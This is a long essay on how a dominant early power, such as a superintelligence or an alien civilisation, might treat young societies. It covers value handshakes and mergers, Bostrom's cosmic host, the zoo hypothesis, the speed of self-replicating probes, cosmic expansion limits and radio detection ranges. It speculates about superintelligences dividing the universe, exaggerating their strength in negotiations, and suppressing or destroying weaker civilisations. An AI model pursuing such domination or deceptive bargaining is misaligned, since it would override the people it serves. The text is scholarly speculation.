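In *The Hour I First Believed*, the essayist Scott Alexander described how two superintelligences might avoid a war. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) introduced the essay by explaining that the day was both Passover and April Fools' Day, and so a suitable time for an atheist to speculate about God. Although Alexander's tone was playful, others have since taken the idea seriously.

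LessWrong's *Value handshakes* quotes a passage in which humans have built a machine that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has reasons not to fight. It might lose and be wiped out. Even if it won, it would have put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and it might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party. Nobody knows what scorched-earth tactics a losing superintelligence might use.

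The two machines could agree to a values handshake instead of fighting. According to *What is a "value handshake"?*, they could divide the universe in proportion to their military strength or chances of victory, which they could probably predict without a fight. If their goals were compatible, they might instead merge into one machine that pursued a weighted average of both sets of goals.

Two civilisations can both gain by dividing what they would otherwise fight over, because a war would destroy some of it. Suppose civilisation A would win a war against civilisation B with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) of the total to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace saves *d* for the two to share. If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, A can expect 0.56 from a war and B 0.24. Any division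 that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76 is better for both than fighting.

A merger is harder to arrange fairly. Suppose that a kilogram of metal makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks, and that the merged machine gives paperclips a weight of 0.7 and thumbtacks 0.3. If each extra paperclip or thumbtack is as valuable as the last, the machine will make only paperclips, because each kilogram is worth more as paperclips. The side that wanted thumbtacks will have given up its goal and got nothing in return. The merger works if each side values extra units less once it has plenty. If value grows with the logarithm of the amount, for example, the machine with the same weights uses 70 per cent of the metal for paperclips and 30 per cent for thumbtacks.

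Merging has an advantage over dividing territory because nobody is left to break the agreement later. But each side must first be sure that the other has disclosed its real goals and will hand over control. Both also have a reason to exaggerate their strength, since strength determines how much weight each side's goals receive.

All this applies to civilisations of nearly equal power, and a society that has only just built its first transmitters is far weaker than a superintelligence. It has almost no chance of winning a war and could do almost no damage in one, so peace saves almost nothing for the two sides to share. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes bargains between agents that never communicate but can predict each other. It says that these bargains, like ordinary trade, require the two sides to be close enough in power for the weaker to have something it can do for the stronger.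 According to *Acausal Now*, humans might manage such bargains with aliens at about their own level, but a superintelligence would not cooperate with humans at all.

Because a galaxy is so large, even a very weak society could gain from a bargain. If the power and the society divided 100 billion systems in proportion to their chances of victory, a society with one chance in a billion would get a hundred systems, far more than it has. But the society could not enforce the agreement. The power could take the systems back whenever it liked, so the society's safety would still depend on whether the power cared about the society or about keeping its word.

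Agreements among strong powers don't necessarily protect weak ones, because they restrain their members only from what their merged values forbid. One speaker in *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) discussed the Culture, the interstellar society of Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent Minds live alongside humans and seem fond of them. The speaker saw the Minds as parties to something like a values handshake, who would unite to stop any Mind that began to do something repulsive. But the speaker expected humans in a real version of such a world to be "as irrelevant as the larger agents find convenient", and thought that people today would find the result horrifying.

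### Norms set by other powers

A first power is first only in its own region, and others may exist where it cannot see them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. One of his several separate grounds for believing in it is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

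The host might support norms of conduct, as human societies do, and it could have some influence even over places it cannot reach. Suppose a distant power, B, controls something that another power, A, cares about, and decides what to do with it according to how it expects A to behave. If A understands this, it has a reason to behave well even though B can never visit or punish it. Bostrom therefore thinks that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms, contributes to the common good and doesn't insist on having its own way. It might still be free to use part of its resources for its own purposes. He thinks the host may care less about a newcomer's exact goals than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance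 of a hundred, and a machine with similar preferences would be easy to satisfy.

*Acausal normalcy* describes a society of civilisations that never meet. Each has some say in what the society values or tolerates, and those that dislike a practice can refuse certain kinds of trade, as states do in an embargo.

If such a host exists, it could protect a young society. The first power might spare the society for fear of losing the cooperation of others, or because it sees the society as a future member. Bostrom suggests that a cooperative new superintelligence could be a valuable trading partner. This partly answers the objection that the weak have nothing to offer, because a society with nothing to offer now may have a good deal in a thousand years, though that prospect also makes it a potential rival.

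*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's idea, distinguishes norms from domination. A norm survives because several parties expect each other to comply with it and can enforce it by what they do or withhold. A rule is domination if one party can impose it on the rest with negligible effort, and a first power would be in that position towards a society with one planet. According to the critique, cosmic norms would also fail to form if one power were far stronger than the others, if promises were not credible over interstellar distances, or if conquest took fewer resources than influence. Powers that never meet may also think too differently to predict one another.

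Even if norms did form, nobody knows what they would require. Bostrom accepts that the members of the host might work at cross-purposes. His list of ways the host might weigh its members' wishes includes giving more votes to earlier civilisations or to more powerful ones, and a young society would do badly under either. A host made up mostly of successful conquerors might even approve of suppression. The argument gives a first power a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible, but it can't show whether the host's opinion would raise or lower *v*.

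### Powers that stay at home

Some writers doubt that an advanced civilisation would want an empire. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two simplified models. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses the resources of an ever larger volume of space. A "city-state" stays in its own planetary system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on making better use of what it has.

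His main argument is that a civilisation of machines or uploaded minds would have little motive to expand. Humans spread over the Earth, he says, partly because natural selection favours organisms that fill every available niche and leave many offspring, but machines and uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on. He finds it inconsistent that many futurists explain human expansion by evolution and then expect our machine descendants, who would no longer evolve in that way, to expand even faster.

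He adds practical reasons. A civilisation that depends on computing loses efficiency as it spreads out, because communication becomes slower and noisier. It also would not have to leave when its star grew old. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 per cent of the star's mass into usable energy, and by his account the gravitational field of the dead remnant holds at least ten times as much. Conquest would take a lot of resources if anyone resisted, and the fleets a state maintained for it might one day be used against its own citizens. He also appeals to history, in which city-states have been far more common than empires, but admits this is his weakest argument.

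If Ćirković is right about motive, a city-state would have no use for its neighbours' planets, so the resource argument for suppression largely disappears, but the security argument remains. He expects city-states to watch the Galaxy with telescopes and small probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. He also cites Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, compares this with an explanation from Haqq-Misra and Baum, in which rapid expansion is unsustainable and civilisations stay compact or grow very slowly. Under their explanation nobody would need to interfere with a young society, whereas under Parkinson's it would be left alone only until it tried to expand beyond its home.

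The motive for expansion may not be only biological. Instrumental convergence gives even a machine without genes a reason to collect energy and matter if it can use them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* also reports Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that even if a civilisation agrees not to expand, a splinter group can launch its own mission once the cost has fallen far enough. The majority might then expand too, just to keep resources away from splinter groups and rivals. Ćirković thinks that only a tiny or vanishing proportion of civilisations would build empires, but as Hart pointed out, one is enough to fill a galaxy unless somebody stops it.

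That objection weakens Ćirković's account of the quiet sky more than his account of a first power. If nearly all civilisations become city-states, the first one probably will too, and any later empire-builders will face an older neighbour that has been watching them from the start.

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio make a similar case in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They suggest that machines may overtake humans within another century or two and then last for billions of years. If intelligence elsewhere has taken the same course, most aliens are machines. Rees and Livio argue that these machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, since natural selection would not have shaped them, and that they might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

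"Need not" is the right strength for this claim. Natural selection can return wherever things copy themselves imperfectly, and Benford feared this would happen to self-replicating probes. Probes that copied themselves faster would become more common, whatever their designers had intended. A single machine that never reproduced would avoid this, but it would still have to remain contemplative for as long as it lasted. Rees and Livio also conclude that we won't be able to fathom the motives of such beings. If so, we have no better reason to expect them to be contemplative than to expect them to conquer others.

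### The zoo

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that advanced civilisations know about the Earth and deliberately avoid contact with it. Baum and colleagues compare this to treating the planet as a wildlife preserve. The civilisations might be waiting to contact us until we meet some standard, such as sending deliberate messages to the stars, building a sustainable economy or achieving international unity.

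The keepers might adopt such a policy because they believe a society has a right to develop in its own way, because they fear contaminating its biology, or because they want to spare it the shock of meeting them. Baum and colleagues note that Stone Age cultures have usually not survived contact with modern ones, and that even friendly visitors might demoralise us so badly that our society collapsed. A more cautious keeper might avoid contact because it sees risks to itself and no benefits.

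Curiosity is another motive, and it answers the objection about having nothing to offer better than most. Observers can learn things from a society that developed without outside influence that they couldn't learn from one they had already changed. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the writer John Smart argues that advanced civilisations want to increase intelligence and that a variety of independently developed societies helps them do so. He therefore expects an ethical rule against sending messages to young societies, because outside messages would make them more alike. But curiosity may not protect a society for long, since it would be less useful to its observers once they had recorded everything they wanted to know. Ball himself suggested a variant, which he called "morbid" and "grotesque", in which the Earth is a laboratory rather than a reserve.

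The usual objection is that every civilisation, and every faction within each, would have to obey the ban on contact. A single dissident group with a transmitter could end it by contacting us. The more civilisations there are, the more likely one is to break the ban, which may have to last for millions of years.

The objection is much weaker if there is a dominant first power. A lone power doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and if it arose a hundred million years before the next civilisation, it could set the conditions under which every later one developed. Anyone who believes that a first power could find and suppress every rival should also believe that it could find and protect them, because both require the same reach and control. It may be that no power could enforce one rule across a galaxy, but that would limit suppression as much as protection.

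A more serious difficulty arises when the protected society starts to build starships. If the zoo's keepers do nothing, they run the same risk as a power that ignores the society altogether. If they are ready to step in, their policy was containment all along, with a long period of freedom before the limits became visible. A zoo can therefore keep a young society safe, but its keepers may never let that society leave.

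Ćirković dismisses the zoo hypothesis as too speculative. It is hard to test, because keepers who hid well enough would leave no evidence. That is a reason not to believe that Earth is in a zoo, but it doesn't show that a power would never want to keep one.

### Help, and harm on ethical grounds

Baum and colleagues tried to list the possible outcomes of contact and sorted them into good, neutral or bad for humanity. In the good outcomes, the visitors might discuss mathematics and physics with us, help us end hunger and disease, or advise us on surviving our own technology. The bad outcomes take up more of the list, but the researchers give no probabilities and warn that listing more harmful scenarios doesn't make harm more likely.

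They do offer two reasons to expect cooperation. Aggression is dangerous for the aggressor, so civilisations that survive for a long time may tend to be those that have given it up. They also argue that exponential growth probably cannot continue across a galaxy, so a long-lived civilisation has probably learned to live within its own resources and does not need ours. But they recognise that a civilisation could still consume the Earth if it had collapsed, recovered and begun to expand again, or if it were growing at the fastest rate it could sustain. The argument about aggression is also less convincing for a first power than for other civilisations, because a power that never met an equal would never have suffered for its aggression.

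The most useful part of their analysis separates a civilisation's concern for others from its effect on them. A selfish civilisation, in their terms, values nothing except itself for its own sake. A universalist one values the same things wherever they occur, whether these are lives, happiness, ecosystems or civilisations. Either kind could be dangerous. Shklovskii and Sagan's suggestion that a species might wish to be the sole power in the Galaxy describes a selfish threat. But a universalist civilisation might decide that our planet's resources could support more lives, or happier ones, without us. One that valued ecosystems might remove humans for the sake of the rest of life on Earth, as a few humans have proposed.

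Even a power that valued civilisations for their own sake might attack one of them to save the others. Baum and colleagues imagine observers who see how quickly we have spread over the Earth and how many species we have destroyed, and conclude that we would do the same to the Galaxy. These observers would have reason to act early, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands. They could detect changes in the Earth's atmosphere from a distance, even without picking up our radio signals. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that humanity avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation.

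In the table's terms, a power can care deeply about other minds and still give our society a negative *v*, which weakens the many arguments that treat moral progress as a guarantee of safety. But the scenario requires the observers to doubt that we can change our ways or that anyone could make us. A power able to cross interstellar space and destroy a civilisation should usually be able to confine it to one planetary system instead, which would protect others just as well. A universalist that valued our survival would therefore have grounds to destroy us only if it thought containment was likely to fail or would use resources that could save more lives elsewhere.

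## How far and how fast such a power could spread

A first power that wants to contain, protect or eliminate a distant society has to get machines there. How soon self-replicating probes could arrive depends on how long each step of their life cycle takes.

### From one probe to a galaxy

Each cycle of expansion begins when the power launches a probe towards a nearby star, using a rocket or a fixed installation such as a laser that pushes it. The probe cruises for decades or centuries with most of its contents inert. It brakes as it approaches, because it can't land at a tenth of the speed of light. Once on an asteroid or small moon, it unfolds solar collectors, mines the rock and builds factories that make copies of the probe. It then launches the copies towards stars further out.

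The engineer Robert Freitas published a detailed design for such a machine in 1980. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the part that copies itself would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it would gather fuel slowly. They consider the design so cautious that they treat its weight as an upper limit.

The outer edge of the region that the probes have reached is called the front. Its speed is the length of one hop divided by the time a hop takes, including the stop for copying:

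front speed = hop distance / (travel time + copying time).

Suppose the hops are 10 light years long, the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and copying takes 100 years. Each hop then takes 200 years, so the front moves at 0.05 of light speed and crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 2 million years. With Freitas's 500 years of copying, the crossing would take 6 million years. Making the probes five times faster, at half the speed of light, only shortens the 2-million-year crossing to 1.2 million years, because copying still adds 100 years to each hop. Hops of 100 light years require fewer stops for copying, so even the slower probes could cross in 1.1 million years.

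*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) quotes an even shorter estimate from Hart, who concluded that colonists travelling at a tenth of light speed without pausing between trips would traverse most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If they paused for as long as they travelled, the time would double to 1.3 million years, still within the two million years on which his argument relied.

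The number of probes hardly affects these times, which depend mainly on distance. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, point out that one settled system needs only about 36 doublings to become 100 billion. At 200 years per doubling, that would take little more than 7,000 years.

### Gaps in the network

The example assumes that every hop ends at a system the probes can use. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues instead built a model in which only some systems are suitable, each probe has a limited range, and the stars move. Their paper's title refers to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a world that ought to be habitable proves impossible to settle.

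If the stars stood still, the expansion could stall. The researchers found that almost all suitable systems join into a single network once the average distance from a suitable system to its fourth-nearest suitable neighbour is within a probe's range. At the density of stars near the Sun, probes with a range of 10 light years could spread freely if about 38 per cent of systems were suitable. If far fewer were suitable, the probes would fill a small group of neighbouring systems and stop.

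Stars near the Sun typically drift past each other at about 30 kilometres per second, which brings new systems into range and carries the settlements along. The fastest stars, moving at roughly 100 kilometres per second, would take a settlement across the Galaxy in 300 million years, about 3 per cent of the Galaxy's age. The researchers treat this as the upper limit on the crossing time, however slow the probes are. They tested the model in simulated boxes only a few hundred light years across, each containing 10,000 suitable systems, and scaled the results up. They left out the Galaxy's uneven rotation, which they expect would mix the stars and speed up the spread.

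A civilisation that crosses the Galaxy may still leave much of it empty, because settlements can fail. In the model, a settlement dies when it stops launching probes, whether through extinction, exhausted resources or a lasting change of culture. If settlements last for an average time *L*, and each needs a time *T* to launch a probe to another suitable system, the settled fraction levels off at 1 − *T*/*L*. If *T* is 250,000 years and *L* is a million, three quarters of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the formula predicts that settlement dies out. In the simulations, some clusters survived even then because neighbouring systems kept resettling each other, but large empty regions lay between the clusters. In one such run, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without being settled.

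A young society could develop undisturbed in one of those empty regions, but a first power that wanted a monitor in every system would leave fewer such regions. Its machines would need rock and starlight rather than a habitable planet, so nearly every system would be suitable. It could also deliberately replace dead outposts, whereas the simulated settlements send a probe to whichever empty system they can reach soonest. Gaps would remain if outposts failed faster than neighbouring outposts detected and replaced them.

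### Whether the growth could last

Haqq-Misra and Baum object that fast expansion may be unsustainable. Human populations that grow exponentially often, and perhaps always, exhaust their resources, because the Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, where the loss of resources probably contributed to a steep fall in population. Equally intelligent peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly. A civilisation elsewhere might therefore have grown too slowly to cross the Galaxy yet, or have grown quickly and collapsed.

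Settlement can spread very slowly in models where crowding drives it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a 1981 calculation by William Newman and Carl Sagan in which a civilisation with low population growth might take longer than the age of the Galaxy to fill it. They also repeat the objection that emigration to other stars could hardly relieve crowding at home, so population pressure is an odd motive to assume.

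Machines spreading at a constant speed need to multiply exponentially only for a short time. In the worked example, after 3,000 years the front has travelled 150 light years and encloses about 32,500 systems, roughly as many as 15 doublings would produce. After that, the machines can multiply faster than they can reach new systems. Another 3,000 years increases the total only eightfold, because the volume grows with the cube of the radius, and growth slows again once the front spans the thickness of the Galaxy's disc.

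The sustainability objection therefore applies best to a civilisation that expands because it is using up its home, and much less to a power that sends out machines for security and has each one mine a single asteroid, copy itself a few times and stop. Such a power could still collapse for other reasons during the two million years. Its probes might carry on without it, though whether they would still carry out its policy is a question of control.

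### Other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one planetary system could launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach, without the short trips and resource-gathering stops that most models of settlement assume. A probe has to speed up and slow down whether its target galaxy is near or far, and a longer trip only adds coasting time.

This would take a great deal of energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose to get by dismantling Mercury. Machines powered at first by a square kilometre of solar panels on the surface would dig up the planet and send the material into orbit round the Sun. There it would be made into mirrors and generators, which would provide power for faster digging. They assume that a third of the sunlight collected becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under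 these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's light. The swarm powers launchers such as lasers or coilguns (which accelerate a craft with a series of electromagnets). The launchers turn half the energy supplied into motion, and the probes carry fuel only for braking. The table gives the results for a 30-gram replicator, the self-copying payload.

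| Launch speed | Brakes | Mass of each probe at launch | Farthest target, at today's distance | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

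The six hours in the paper's title are the time the swarm would need to power the fusion launches. The figure of 30 grams is based on nature, where an acorn can weigh a gram and use sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in suitable soil and air, while a probe would have to start on bare rock. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's, the launches would need between about 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is a very long time for a human government, but negligible compared with the journey times.

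The same launchers could reach every star in our galaxy, which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate has about 250 billion. On their assumptions about power and fusion engines, sending a 500-tonne replicator to each star at a tenth of light speed would take about 34 days of the swarm's output. The probes would fly directly to their targets without stopping to copy themselves, and even a journey of 100,000 light years would take a million years.

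Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies are close enough for probes launched from them to have reached us by now. If the probes left a billion years ago and travelled at half the speed of light, the number is about 263,000. If they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, it is 388 million.

"Eternity in Six Hours" uses exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself using material from an asteroid, or begun to take a planet apart. The paper makes a good case that energy would not be the obstacle, but it can't show that the machines would work.

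### Braking, dust and copying errors

The fuel needed for braking rises steeply with speed, because a rocket must also slow down its unburned fuel. To stop a 30-gram payload travelling at half the speed of light, a fission rocket must weigh 31 tonnes when it begins to brake. At 80 per cent of light speed it must weigh 32 million tonnes, and at 99 per cent it would be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission design is open to doubt, since it assumes that the rocket releases 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available in its fuel. A less efficient rocket would need vastly more fuel. A probe might instead slow down by dragging a magnetic field through the gas of the target galaxy. Travel within one galaxy is much easier, since by the same calculation a fission rocket travelling at a tenth of light speed must begin braking with only about 12 times the mass it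 delivers.

Dust is dangerous because a probe would hit it so fast. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that an unshielded probe could survive a blast as strong as a grenade's. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit it that hard. Using an estimate of the dust between galaxies, they calculated that 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant target, and they allowed for 40.

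The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the most distant target would need more than 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg feared that this would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small group of galaxies bound to ours by gravity. But by their formula, 31 probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy a tenth as far away, at about 1.3 billion light years, which is far outside the Local Group.

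Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that each probe can fold up while it coasts, exposing only one square centimetre to the dust, is harder to accept. A 35-tonne rod of solid uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A realistic fission probe would be much wider, hit far more grains and need a shield, which the calculation leaves out. Dust is thicker inside galaxies, and they think it may be impossible to launch the fastest probes directly from the Sun, so they suggest a few staging posts outside the Galaxy. Dust is less dangerous to a probe that travels between stars at a tenth of light speed, because each grain hits with about one twelve-hundredth of the energy it would have at 99 per cent of light speed.

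Copying errors are a bigger problem when probes spread in short hops. With hops of 10 light years, it takes some 10,000 generations of probes to reach the far side of the Galaxy. Suppose that one copy in 100,000 has a fault that alters its behaviour and that safeguards such as checksums miss. The line leading to the distant probe then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of picking up at least one such fault. If the power launches probes directly at distant targets, it can reach nearly every star in two or three generations, and the chance over three generations is 0.003 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg expect having fewer generations to leave much less room for evolution and make the project easier to control from the centre.

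But having fewer generations would not eliminate faulty machines. At the same error rate, a power that made 100 billion probes would still produce about a million with new faults. Most of these would have few or no descendants, but a power that feared runaway replication would have to worry about each one.

### The limit set by cosmic expansion

Most of the observable universe is out of reach even at the speed of light, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) explains that matter thins out as space grows, but dark energy, in the form of a cosmological constant, keeps the same density and has a repulsive effect. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light sent out today will travel forever, but it will pass fewer and fewer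 galaxies as the gaps ahead of it widen.

Ord puts the limit of what anything from Earth could still affect at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars. This is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe, which extends to regions that are now 46.4 billion light years away. Any galaxy with a redshift (the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe) above 1.8 is beyond the limit. Its light left when the universe was less than about 36 per cent of its present size.

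A craft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can travel up to that fraction of light's limit of 16.5 billion light years. At a tenth of light speed, it could travel 1.65 billion light years and reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth of the number light could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would travel less far than this rule implies, because they coast and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them. Ord's galaxy count is also not directly comparable with theirs, since he counts about two and a half times as many galaxies in the same volume.

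The Virgo Cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so reaching it at half the speed of light would take about 100 million years. Ord estimates that a power travelling at nearly the speed of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within its range, and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent. After about 150 billion years, nothing could travel from the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies, to any other group.

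Even so, a power would have little reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, only one part in five billion of the volume available. A million years of delay loses about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a billion years about 20 per cent. Soares is therefore right that delay loses galaxies, but this gives a machine very little reason not to spare the Earth.

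All these limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord warns that this is not settled, and that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of cosmology. If the acceleration stopped, the region within reach could be far larger.

A power that starts earlier can reach more of the universe. The difference is small for a delay of a few years, but it could be large between civilisations that arise billions of years apart. A signal sent when the universe was 4.1 billion years old could eventually reach places that are now 31 billion light years away. A power that began expanding then, with ships close to light speed, would have had about seven times as much of the universe within reach as one that began today.

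"Every society" in the conjecture can therefore only mean those inside a sphere around the power's birthplace, and that sphere is smaller if the power starts later or its ships are slower. A power that stays in its own galaxy could fill that galaxy with its machines within a few million years. If it tried to spread further, its ships would still not have reached most of the sphere billions of years after they left, and societies could arise, spread or die out there in the meantime.

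## How far away a radio-emitting society can be heard

Step 4 of the argument requires a first power to find a young society by its radio emissions. Whether the first power can detect them depends on the transmitter, the distance, the receiver, and whether the transmitter ever points toward it.

### The range formula

Radio waves grow weaker as they spread out. If a transmitter sends power *W* equally in all directions, that power covers a sphere of area 4π*d*² by the time it has travelled a distance *d*. Each square metre of a listener's antenna then receives *W* / 4π*d*², which is called the flux. If *F* is the weakest flux the listener can detect, the greatest range is

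*d* = √(*W* / 4π*F*).

Most high-power transmitters use a beam, so *W* in this formula is the effective radiated power, which is the power a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright as the beam does from inside it. A beam that covers a hundred-millionth of the sky makes its transmitter look a hundred million times as powerful to observers inside the beam, while those outside receive almost nothing.

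The weakest detectable flux depends on the receiver. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, used a formula equivalent to

*F* = *s* × (2*kT* / *A*) × √(*B* / *t*).

*A* is the collecting area of the antenna, *T* is a temperature that expresses how noisy the receiver is, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the signal spreads, and *t* is the listening time. *s* is the required ratio of the signal to the random fluctuations in the noise, which the researchers set at five. A bigger antenna collects more signal, and a wider bandwidth lets in more noise. Listening for longer averages out the noise, but only slowly.

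Their most powerful transmitter is the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which astronomers used to study planets and asteroids until the telescope collapsed in 2020. Its effective radiated power was about 20 trillion watts. The receiver is the mid-frequency part of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a group of radio telescopes under construction, for which 2*kT*/*A* is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−26</sup> watts per square metre per hertz. With a bandwidth of 0.01 hertz and an hour of listening,

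*F* = 5 × 1.5 × 10<sup>−26</sup> × √(0.01 / 3,600) = 1.25 × 10<sup>−28</sup> watts per square metre.

The first formula then gives a range of 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> metres, or about 12,000 light years.

At 1,000 times that distance, the flux would be a million times weaker, so the listener would need a million times the collecting area, other things equal. With the same antenna, it would have to listen a trillion times as long, because *F* falls only with the square root of time, and the hour would become 114 million years. Spreading the signal over a wider bandwidth can also shorten its range. If Arecibo had spread the same power over 20 megahertz, and the listener did not know the signal's pattern in advance, the range would have been about 56 light years.

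Estimates of how far away a listener could detect an Arecibo-class radar therefore vary enormously. According to *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), an all-sky survey with a low-frequency array in California could detect one only out to 3 or 4 parsecs (10 to 13 light years). That is about a thousandth of the range Sheikh and colleagues calculated, because the survey needs almost a million times as much flux to detect a signal.

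### What the Earth transmits

Television goes out in nearly all directions but is the weakest of the main sources. A station puts much of its power into a carrier wave, a steady tone no more than about a hertz wide. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) puts the effective power of the Earth's UHF television at about 5 megawatts. The antennas aim at the horizon, where the viewers are, so the Earth's rotation sweeps each transmitter's signal across most of the sky twice a day, as *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013) explains.

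Mobile phone masts send out far more power in total. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, added up the masts in a public database with more than 30 million entries. As seen from one nearby star, the total peaks at about 4 gigawatts, mostly from the east coast of China. But each signal can be 20 megahertz wide, which makes it hard to tell from noise. Saide and colleagues calculated that a telescope like the one at Green Bank in West Virginia, listening for five minutes from 10 light years away, could detect the masts only if they emitted 14,000 gigawatts, about 3,600 times the peak. The full SKA, listening for several hours, would still need them to emit about 75 times the peak.

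The range of military radar is harder to estimate. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* puts the effective power of early-warning radars at 0.1 to 1 gigawatt, while the transmitter that Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe has about 3 gigawatts. They assume its signal is a tone a tenth of a hertz wide and calculate that a listener with a square kilometre of antenna could detect it from 60,000 light years away. That figure looks like an error, since their own formula gives closer to 3,000. Billingham and Benford say that radars that hop across a wide band of frequencies have replaced the powerful over-the-horizon radars of the Cold War, and they consider the newer radars undetectable from other stars. Airport radar is weaker, but *On the abundance of extraterrestrial life after the Kepler mission* (Wandel, 2014) reports that the Square Kilometre Array could detect it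 from 30 light years away.

Links to spacecraft use much narrower beams. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) analyses 20 years of schedules from the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant probes. A typical transmission uses 20 kilowatts, which a 70-metre dish concentrates into a beam with an effective power of about 420 gigawatts. Over that period the beams covered about 15 per cent of the sky, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit.

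| Source | Effective radiated power | Spread of the signal | Exposure of any one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television carriers | About 5 megawatts | Wide, towards the horizon | Twice a day from each station, for most stars |
| All mobile masts | Up to 4 gigawatts | Wide, towards the horizon | Nearly constant, with daily peaks |
| Early-warning radar | 0.1 to 3 gigawatts | A narrow beam that scans | Brief but repeated |
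| Deep-space links | About 420 gigawatts | Less than 0.3 degrees | About one chance in 500,000 at a random moment |
| Planetary radar | About 20 trillion watts | About a hundred-millionth of the sky | None at all for most stars |

The strongest transmitters are therefore the least likely to point at any given star. But the figure for deep-space links is an average, and a well-informed listener could do much better. Spacecraft at Mars receive a large share of the traffic, and the beam continues past the planet. Fan and colleagues found that a listener who watched when Earth and Mars were aligned in their sky would have had a 77 per cent chance of catching a transmission, some 400,000 times the chance of a random observer at a random time. A telescope like the one at Green Bank could detect a typical transmission from about 7 parsecs, or 23 light years.

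### Earth Detecting Earth

Sheikh and colleagues asked how far away present-day Earth could detect a copy of itself. For each kind of evidence, they calculated the greatest distance at which the best suitable instrument could detect it. They considered only transmitters and industrial side effects that humans have already produced, and only telescopes that exist or are planned for the near future. In nearly every case, they required the signal to be at least five times the noise.

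| Evidence | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light years |
| Deep-space links | 65 light years |
| Lasers used to communicate with spacecraft | 5.9 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution in the atmosphere | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile masts | 4.0 light years |
| A probe like Voyager transmitting to Earth | 0.97 light years |
| City lights | 0.036 light years |
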